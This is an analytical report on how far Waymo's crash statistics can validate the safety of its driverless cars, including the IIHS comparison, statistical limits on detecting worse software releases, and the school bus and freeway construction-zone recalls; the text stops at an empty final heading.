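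The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles between crashes, because the same gain in miles between crashes can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes cuts the crash rate by 50%, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

Researchers from Waymo and other organizations wrote the checklist, which is now being developed into an international standard. Waymo has published an assessment of its own methods against it. The checklist makes a study's choices visible, but two studies that follow it can still produce quite different benchmarks.

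### The insurers' study

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Waymo raises the human crash count to include crashes that people didn't report. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), instead reduces the Waymo count to crashes that a person would have reported.

The study began with 1,692 SGO records from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 separate incidents, and excluding events that took place off public roads, were not crashes, or happened under human control left 736. The three researchers then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver.

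| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The combined human crash rate weights each city by the miles people drive there. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

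In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, where 1.9 would be expected at the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the accompanying news release, gives this difference of about 0.1 crashes as 4%. With only two crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, which is consistent with Waymo being either far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

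The judgement about which crashes to count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 4.06. Teoh and colleagues classified 64 of them as reportable, and would have had to classify about 200 that way for Waymo to match human drivers. An error that large seems unlikely, but the written accounts do omit details. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to SGO reports from all operators. Of the crashes where the report's data fields named a police agency, the model rated 46% as not reportable because the written account never mentioned the police. Even if Teoh and colleagues missed half of the crashes that belonged in their count, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

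In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the methods are so different. However, the underlying rates differ widely. The IIHS study has 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, each about 40% of the corresponding rate Waymo reports.

The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. The human injury rate there is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts its taxis serve. Waymo's approach is fairer for a downtown taxi service, but with a gap this wide, its 90% reduction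 in San Francisco injury crashes is less certain than the narrow statistical interval suggests. Using IIHS figures for both Waymo and human drivers gives a reduction of 76%, based on five Waymo crashes.

### Rear-end collisions and empty cars

Comparing crashes by type is another way to check the totals. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often. The 40% difference is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

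Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when the Waymo car made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. This pattern is what one would expect from a good driver, since careful driving can't fully prevent other people's mistakes, but it would also fit a car that brakes unexpectedly.

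Jang compares the mix of crash types for all automated cars with the mix for human drivers. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can't show which group crashes more often, but it also doesn't depend on companies' own mileage counts. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. Both findings are consistent with the large reductions Waymo reports for those types.

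Injury rates are hard to compare because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars injure someone. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Comparing airbag deployments avoids this problem, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction is 82% in both the airbag and injury comparisons.

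All of these crash rates still rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. American companies must report their automated cars' crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo published mileage in enough detail for Teoh and colleagues to use. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving.

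## What crash rates can and cannot validate

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes applies to driving that has already happened. Crash data are much weaker evidence about whether Waymo's predictions before release were accurate, whether the next release will be as safe, and whether the service will be as safe in a new city or on a new type of road.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What crash data supply |
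|---|---|---|
| The past fleet crashed less than human drivers | Crashes, miles and a fair human rate | Nearly everything, except for deaths |
| Waymo's predictions were accurate | Predictions written down before each release, and the crashes that followed | Only the crashes |
| The next release will be as safe | Tests of the new software, and reasons to think the changes did no harm | A starting point, and a slow check afterwards |
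| The service will be as safe in new conditions | Knowledge of how the conditions differ and how the car handles them | Results from other places |

### The past fleet and the credibility paradox

On the streets where it drove, Waymo's past fleet had lower rates of injury and airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers. Plausible errors in the human benchmark are much too small to explain the difference. Whether the fleet was safe enough is a separate question for the safety case.

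The comparison is weaker for the least and most severe crashes, because of the "credibility paradox" that Favaro and colleagues describe. Data on human drivers omits many minor crashes. According to the federal estimates they cite, 59.7% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to police, and contacts without damage are even harder to find in any database. Waymo's own data is limited for severe crashes because a safe fleet has so few of them, and the safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure their safety.

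Injury crashes fall in between, but the human count still depends on an estimate of how many go unreported. Favaro and colleagues cite an estimate that police never record 24.3% of injury crashes, while Waymo now uses 32%. Switching from 24.3% to 32% raises the estimated human injury crash rate by 11%, even though the number of recorded crashes is the same.

To improve its comparison with human drivers, Waymo supplements police data with dashcam footage and studies that record ordinary driving, which capture more minor human crashes. It also compares crashes by type and severity to check whether the results are consistent. Waymo's rates are lower than human drivers' for crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries. Concluding that its rate of fatal crashes is also lower would require assuming that its serious crashes are no more likely to kill than those of human drivers.

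More driving has also reduced the problem of having too few crashes to compare. The first million driverless miles included no reported injuries and only two collisions comparable to those in a federal sample of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. By June 2026 the record was long enough to compare rates of serious injury, but still too short to compare rates of death.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

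In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a confidence level C and a death rate per mile F, the distance is:

miles = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

With C at 95%, this gives 275 million miles. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. When three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Zero deaths in M million miles therefore rules out a death rate above 3 ÷ M per million miles, with 95% confidence.

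Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. With no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. But Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, so an outsider can't assume there were none. It includes deaths in its serious-injury category, which contains three crashes, not counting any whose police reports are still missing. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three to about 711 million.

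The national rate isn't a fair benchmark for a city taxi service. It covers freeways and rural roads as well as city streets and includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Waymo has published more suitable benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will use them once it has enough miles for a meaningful test. Choosing the benchmark in advance is good practice because it prevents the company from picking whichever one makes the result look best. Waymo could still publish the count of deaths in the meantime.

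Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

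Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they put cars on sale. Waymo's mileage is consistent with that conclusion, because its cars drove those miles in service, after the company had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough.

### Checking Waymo's predictions

People can check a prediction's accuracy only if someone recorded it before the outcome was known. Favarò and colleagues say that monitoring after launch shows whether the cars perform in line with the targets behind their approval. Waymo therefore has an internal process for making this comparison. Waymo has not published its results for individual releases, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

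Comparing a release's crash rate with that of human drivers doesn't test whether reviewers predicted the rate accurately. If they predicted 0.3 injury crashes per million miles and the release had 0.67, the rate would still be 82% below the human benchmark, but more than twice the prediction. An error of that size could lead the Safety Board to approve a dangerous release elsewhere.

A useful publication would give, for each release:

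- the predicted crash rate at each level of severity, with its uncertainty and the date of the prediction
- the planned mix of cities, roads and conditions
- the miles driven and the crashes that followed
- any restrictions Waymo imposed along the way, since these change what the crash rate measures

Readers could not judge a prediction's accuracy well from one release. If the predicted rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they should expect about 17 in 25 million miles, but any count from 9 to 25 would be consistent with the prediction. Across ten such releases, they should expect about 168 injury crashes, enough to detect an average error in the predictions of more than about 15%.

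Any comparison of predicted and actual crash rates has to allow for a selection effect. Waymo only deploys releases with good predictions, and some predictions are good because the simulator happened to be too optimistic about that version. The approved releases would therefore tend to do somewhat worse than predicted, even if Waymo's methods were unbiased on average across all candidates.

Two early data releases allow a very rough comparison. Waymo's Phoenix data from 2020, which included simulated contacts, had 7.7 contacts per million miles. The first million driverless miles had 20 contacts, about 2.6 times that rate, but no reported injuries. The gap doesn't show that the simulations were wrong, because the Phoenix rate was not a forecast for the later service, which used newer software and had expanded into California. Predictions need to specify the software and conditions they cover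 so that later crash rates can be compared with them.

### A release that is 50% worse

Crash data can reveal a bad release only after the release has had enough crashes. At the pace of early 2026, the whole fleet could drive 25 million miles in about six weeks. Over that distance, a release with the old rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have about 17 injury crashes on average, and one with a rate 50% higher would have about 25.

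Crash counts vary by chance, so an analyst has to choose how many crashes should raise an alarm. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% requires a threshold of 25 injury crashes. A release with a 50% higher injury crash rate will reach that threshold only about half the time. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, treating the old rates as exact.

| Outcome | Expected crashes at the old rate | Expected if 50% worse | Crashes needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if 50% worse |
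|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 16.8 | 25.1 | 25 | 54% |
| Airbag deployment | 7.4 | 11.1 | 13 | 32% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.28 | 0.41 | 2 | 7% |

At this scale, the count of serious injuries is almost useless for detecting a worse release. Even if the release had ten times the rate of serious injuries, the chance of an alarm would be only 76%. Waymo would need about 46 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in the rate of injuries of any kind, and about 2.8 billion miles for serious injuries.

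The comparison with human drivers would not reveal the problem either. A release with 25 injury crashes in 25 million miles has a rate of 1.0 per million miles. That is still 73% below the human benchmark, even though the release had about eight more injury crashes than its predecessor would have had over the same distance.

### How pooled data hide a regression

Waymo's main statistics combine all the driverless miles its cars have driven, whatever software they were using. If the release above added 25 crashes and 25 million miles to the record, total crashes would rise from 183 to 208 and the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.70. The published reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. As the record grows, each new release has even less effect on these figures.

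A change in where the cars drive could hide the increase completely. Waymo's cars have 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.52 in Austin. Moving a tenth of the fleet's miles from Los Angeles to Austin would lower the overall rate by about 5%, even if the software did not improve.

Waymo says it pools miles across releases because small groups of miles give uncertain results, and because its fleet has grown so fast that recent driving makes up most of the total. It also points out that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. These are good reasons to pool when measuring how Waymo's service has affected road safety. But the average of earlier releases is a poor guide to whether a particular release should stay on the road.

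Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for each software release from the public data. They could subtract one cumulative total from the next to get a rate for each quarter, but a quarter may include several releases. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examined 648 Waymo crashes reported between June 2025 and April 2026 and found only three software labels, such as "5th Generation ADS Version 10". Waymo doesn't publish the miles driven under each label. If it published mileage by release, others could calculate separate rates, however uncertain, and combine similar releases where that makes sense.

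### Inferring future safety from past operation

The question of how much a clean record reveals about the future is much older than driverless taxis. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software for aircraft and other uses where a failure could be catastrophic. They asked what an observer with no other knowledge could conclude from a period t₀ without failure. The chance of going a further period t without one is:

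t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

For a type of crash that has never happened in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, Waymo would have a 92% chance of driving the next 25 million miles without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another 271.3 million without one.

That result applies only if the software and the conditions stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", because a change meant to remove one fault can introduce a much worse one. In their view, operation alone can build confidence in a fix only if the new version runs for a long time without a failure.

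Improvements also become harder to demonstrate as software gets better, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold, from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, while the total amount of testing grew nearly 12-fold.

Waymo also argues that good results from past deployments give it more confidence that the same approval process will work in future. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument too. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and an observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 successful releases, that is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%. The remaining chance of a bad release, about one in twenty, is still large for a fleet of this size. The formula also assumes that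 the new release resembles the old ones and that each of those was a success, which 25 million miles of crash data often can't establish.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A stronger conclusion has to draw on something besides the operating record. An assessor can do this with Bayesian inference, starting with a prior (a set of probabilities for different failure rates) and updating it as evidence arrives. But nobody can justify a complete prior for something as rare as a fatal crash. An assessor might defend a statement such as "I am 90% sure the design target has been met", but infinitely many priors fit that statement.

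Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable answer given by any prior that fits what the assessor is prepared to say. In their main example, the assessor wants to be 95% confident that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The design target is a rate 100 times lower. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

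Zhao and colleagues then consider replacing the old version with a new one after those 69 million miles. The result depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles it must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. This is because the strong prior belief was about the old version, and the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

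A longer record for the old version barely lowers the requirement. By the same formula, extending its death-free record from 69 million miles to 276 million lowers the requirement at 80% confidence only from about 170 million miles to about 162 million. Beyond a certain point, a longer record even raises the requirement, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe without showing whether the update made the system less safe.

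Simulations, collision tests and code reviews therefore matter a great deal, even to a company with a huge operating record. They could justify 99% confidence in an update instead of 80%, which in this example saves about 150 million miles. Zhao and colleagues don't provide a way to convert test results into such a percentage, so the assessor still has to choose it by judgement, though the method makes that judgement explicit.

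The method is also easy to misuse. Zhao and colleagues show that the most cautious prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds a similar problem when data lack detail. It studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by failing to intervene. If the log records failures but not their type, even an analysis meant to be conservative can be dangerously optimistic. A total of injury crashes omits similar detail, because it can count a crash caused by needless braking the same as one caused by braking too late.

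*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to a gradual rollout. It aims to keep the risk acceptable at each stage while using safe operation to justify a larger next stage. The operator asks how likely the fleet is to get through a limited period ahead without a failure, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate for all time. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why this is more achievable. After 10 million failure-free miles, the chance of another failure-free million is 91%, and after 100 million, there is the same chance that the next 10 million will be failure-free.

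The first stage is the weak point because the public bears the risk before any operating record exists to justify it. Initial confidence therefore has to come from other evidence. A major software update creates the same problem unless the operator has good reason to apply the earlier evidence to the new version.

### New cities and new roads

Waymo's fleet has fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in all five existing areas, which is encouraging for its expansion. But the reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and it isn't obvious which figure to apply to a new city.

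If human drivers in that city have 4.0 injury crashes per million miles, reductions in this range would give Waymo a rate between 0.4 and 1.4. An analyst could instead apply Waymo's own crash rates, which vary only from 0.52 to 0.86. Both approaches predict that Waymo would be safer than human drivers, and both assume that the new city is no more unfamiliar to the software than the five existing ones were.

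Jang tries to improve on this with a model that gives more weight to data from cities with similar road layouts, populations, crash histories and other features. Boston, for example, resembles San Francisco, while Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The model predicts the rate of all reported crashes, including minor ones.

The estimate for Miami ranges from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the upper end is about 250 times the lower. The middle estimates for the three new cities are also doubtful, because they are between 0.7 and 1.2, while Jang's observed rates in existing cities run from 2.9 to 10.2. The observed rates also have problems, because Jang divided the miles between cities according to their shares of the cumulative total. Austin's share was growing quickly, so its true mileage was probably higher than Jang's figure and its crash rate lower.

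The tests of the model are more informative than its forecasts. When Jang left out one city and predicted its rate from the other three, using a single rate for all cities did very badly. Allowing rates to differ by city helped a lot, but four cities were too few to show whether the similarity measure added anything. Jang estimates that about twelve cities would be needed. For predicting the rate in a new city, Waymo's record is therefore closer to four or five observations than to 271 million.

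*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much to discount old evidence when conditions change. In its example, a car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

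Each additional winter situation counts for less as the winter record grows. With 200 summer situations already completed, 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds almost nothing.

This case is favourable because the conditions become easier and the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the case where both change for future work, although a company entering a new city may well face it. Moving from summer to winter would be harder to justify, since the assessor would have little reason to expect the car to be at least as safe. Waymo's statistics come from cities without appreciable snowfall, so they provide almost no evidence about driving on snow. They also provide little evidence about freeways.

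### Waymo's reply

Waymo relies on collision tests for rare emergencies, and on phased rollout and monitoring for problems that its tests miss. It doesn't claim that its crash statistics can do all this.

Phased rollout works well against the worst failures. If a release that causes ten times as many injury crashes drives only a million miles at first, it would have about 7 such crashes, instead of 168 over 25 million miles. Waymo would probably notice the increase, because such a release would have a 96% chance of causing three or more injury crashes in those million miles, compared with 3% at the old rate. For a release that is 50% worse, the chance is only 8%, so a small first stage does little to catch moderate regressions.

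Monitoring can detect an increase in risk after fewer miles by counting more frequent events. If some kind of dangerous braking happens 100 times as often as an injury crash, Waymo could detect a 50% increase in it after 250,000 miles as easily as it could detect a 50% increase in injury crashes after 25 million miles. Engineers can also find a fault by examining a single event, without waiting for a rate. This is probably the strongest part of Waymo's reply, because the company doesn't have to wait for people to get hurt.

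Using events other than crashes to judge new software requires Waymo to know which events to count and how they relate to injuries. A rise in hard braking might mean that the software is reacting late, or that it is being more careful around pedestrians. Waymo has not published the signals it uses, the levels that trigger action or how well the signals have predicted crashes, so outsiders can't tell how much they make up for the limits of crash rates. Some dangerous driving, such as passing a stopped school bus, can go on for many miles without causing a crash.

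## School bus and construction zone failures that crash rates missed

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. In 2026, they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo recalled its software over both faults and reported no collisions from either, so neither could have raised its published crash rates.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Because Waymo owns the affected cars, it can apply the remedy with a software update, sometimes before it files the notice.

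### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals are off, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars usually stopped or slowed down, but then drove on too early.

In its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traces the fault to an older feature combined with a new software release. The older feature kept the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a waiting Waymo car as blocking the school bus and make the car drive on.

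Littlewood and Strigini's warning about software changes applies here, since an update made a previously harmless feature dangerous. Engineers could easily miss such a fault if they tested predicting what a bus will do separately from avoiding blocking it, because each is sensible on its own. To catch it, they would have needed a test in which the car stops for a school bus and the software then decides that the car is in the way.

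Collision avoidance testing was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it measures how the vehicle responds to conflicts that other road users start. The criterion for rules of the road is more relevant, but Waymo has not said whether the August release passed a test for staying stopped at a school bus or whether its engineers had no such test.

### From the first event to the recall

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the software reached most of the fleet. The first police citation came three days later.

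NHTSA learned of Waymo's school bus problem from the news. In Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for a bus, then steered around its front and drove down its whole left side. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that a media report prompted it. The Standing General Order covers only crashes, so an illegal pass without one can be missing from both the federal reports and the crash rate.

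Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at two million miles a week, and at that rate the cars drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

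The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near school buses during that time. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout had only just begun.

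The Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November.

In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that their behaviour "should be better". A car can be very good at avoiding pedestrians and still break the school bus passing rules that protect children.

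### A remote assistant's wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

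The bus was picking up students at 7:55 in the morning. The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

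This incident put the children in the same danger as the fault in the recall, but its cause was different. The software stopped the car and sent a reasonable question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. The November fix may have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this incident.

The time of day also shows that Waymo was still driving in Austin while buses were picking up students. By then its engineers had done more work on the problem. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) includes a photograph of Waymo testing its software on the district's buses in December. Two days after the January incident, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, and the district's count had reached 24.

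### Whether the school bus fix held

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes NHTSA as identifying "a large number of reported incidents", but the total is not public.

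The problem continued after the fix, but these figures don't show whether the rate fell, because Waymo drove far more miles after the fix than before it. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025. From then until the end of June 2026, it drove about 113 million. If the fix had done nothing, about 86% of the incidents over the whole period would have come after it.

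| Effect of the fix on incidents per mile | Expected share of incidents after the fix |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Half as many | 76% |
| 80% fewer | 56% |
| 90% fewer | 39% |

NHTSA's "majority" could therefore be true whether the fix did nothing or prevented four out of five incidents. The calculation is rough because it uses miles in place of encounters with school buses, ignores school holidays, and stops in June, although NHTSA's investigation continued into November.

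St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo has received no school bus citations since March, which is the company's main evidence of improvement. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time. A citation also requires someone to notice the offence, often with a camera on the bus, and an authority to pursue it. Waymo could provide better evidence by searching its own recordings for every stopped school bus its cars have encountered.

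### Freeway closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's problems with closed freeways began in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo describes these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had better information about closures and better ways to respond to them.

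Despite those measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

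On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and a week later decided on a recall. The recall covered the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Their production dates went back to March 2022, so the weakness had probably existed for a long time, unlike the school bus fault, which a single release introduced.

The remedy was still under development in mid-June, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone, which may be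 a useful backup, although the January school bus incident shows that remote assistance can fail too.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Nusca dates the gradual return of freeway service to late July, so the June date may refer to a limited first stage.

### The November restrictions and recalls

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 6 November, based on the recall documents. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

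Rivers writes that a day after three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* summarizes the California DMV's account, which cites this incident and three entries into construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in the same week as the entries on 9 November. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

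On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one of them concerning closed freeway lanes. Press accounts disagree about how many vehicles that recall covers. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871, which is the figure in the June filing. Rivers gives 4,488 for November, including vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered only the fifth generation.

The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

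In this fault, as in the one with school buses, the car responded correctly at first and then failed to keep doing so. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would miss both faults.

As of 30 November, Waymo still had no final fix for how its cars handle closed lanes. Keeping them off freeways removes the danger for now, but does not show that the software can handle a lane closure.

### How quickly Waymo responded and what happened next

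Waymo usually acted quickly once it recognized a problem. The table shows the time from the earliest event in the available accounts to each fix.

| Problem | Fix | Time to complete it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update | 56 days | More incidents, at an unknown rate |
| Planned closures in Phoenix | Better information and response | Not published | Seven entries in the Bay Area on 18 May |
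| Coned lanes in the Bay Area | Freeway restriction after one day, then new software | 42 days | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Closed lanes in the autumn | Software update | About 36 days | Three entries on 9 November |
| Police directing traffic | Software update | Not published | Too early to judge |

The freeway rows look worse than the school bus row because the same kind of failure kept happening after a specific response. But they don't show a failure rate, because Waymo doesn't publish how many closures its cars passed correctly. A growing freeway service would also encounter more closures each month.

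### Why the crash rates did not change

None of the 24 freeway entries led to a collision, so they could not raise a crash rate. Waymo reported none in November, and TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports none from the 13 entries in April and May. Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets, so it would also have been a poor comparison for a freeway crash.

Twenty-four entries without a collision are only weak evidence that entering a construction zone is safe. If each entry had a 10% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing none in 24. The evidence is even weaker because several cars entered at about the same place and time, probably under similar conditions.

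A single fatal crash would have changed the published crash rates very little. If a Waymo car had killed a child beside a school bus, the number of serious-injury crashes in Waymo's record would have risen from three to four, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

The collision that led to the police-signals recall is different because a crash rate could include it. But Waymo's main comparison would count it only if it injured someone or set off an airbag, and it's unclear from the public accounts whether it did either.

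Records of individual events were much more useful than crash rates for finding all of these faults. For example, a recording of one car driving between cones shows a problem that crash statistics from 271 million miles of driving don't.

### The case that the system worked

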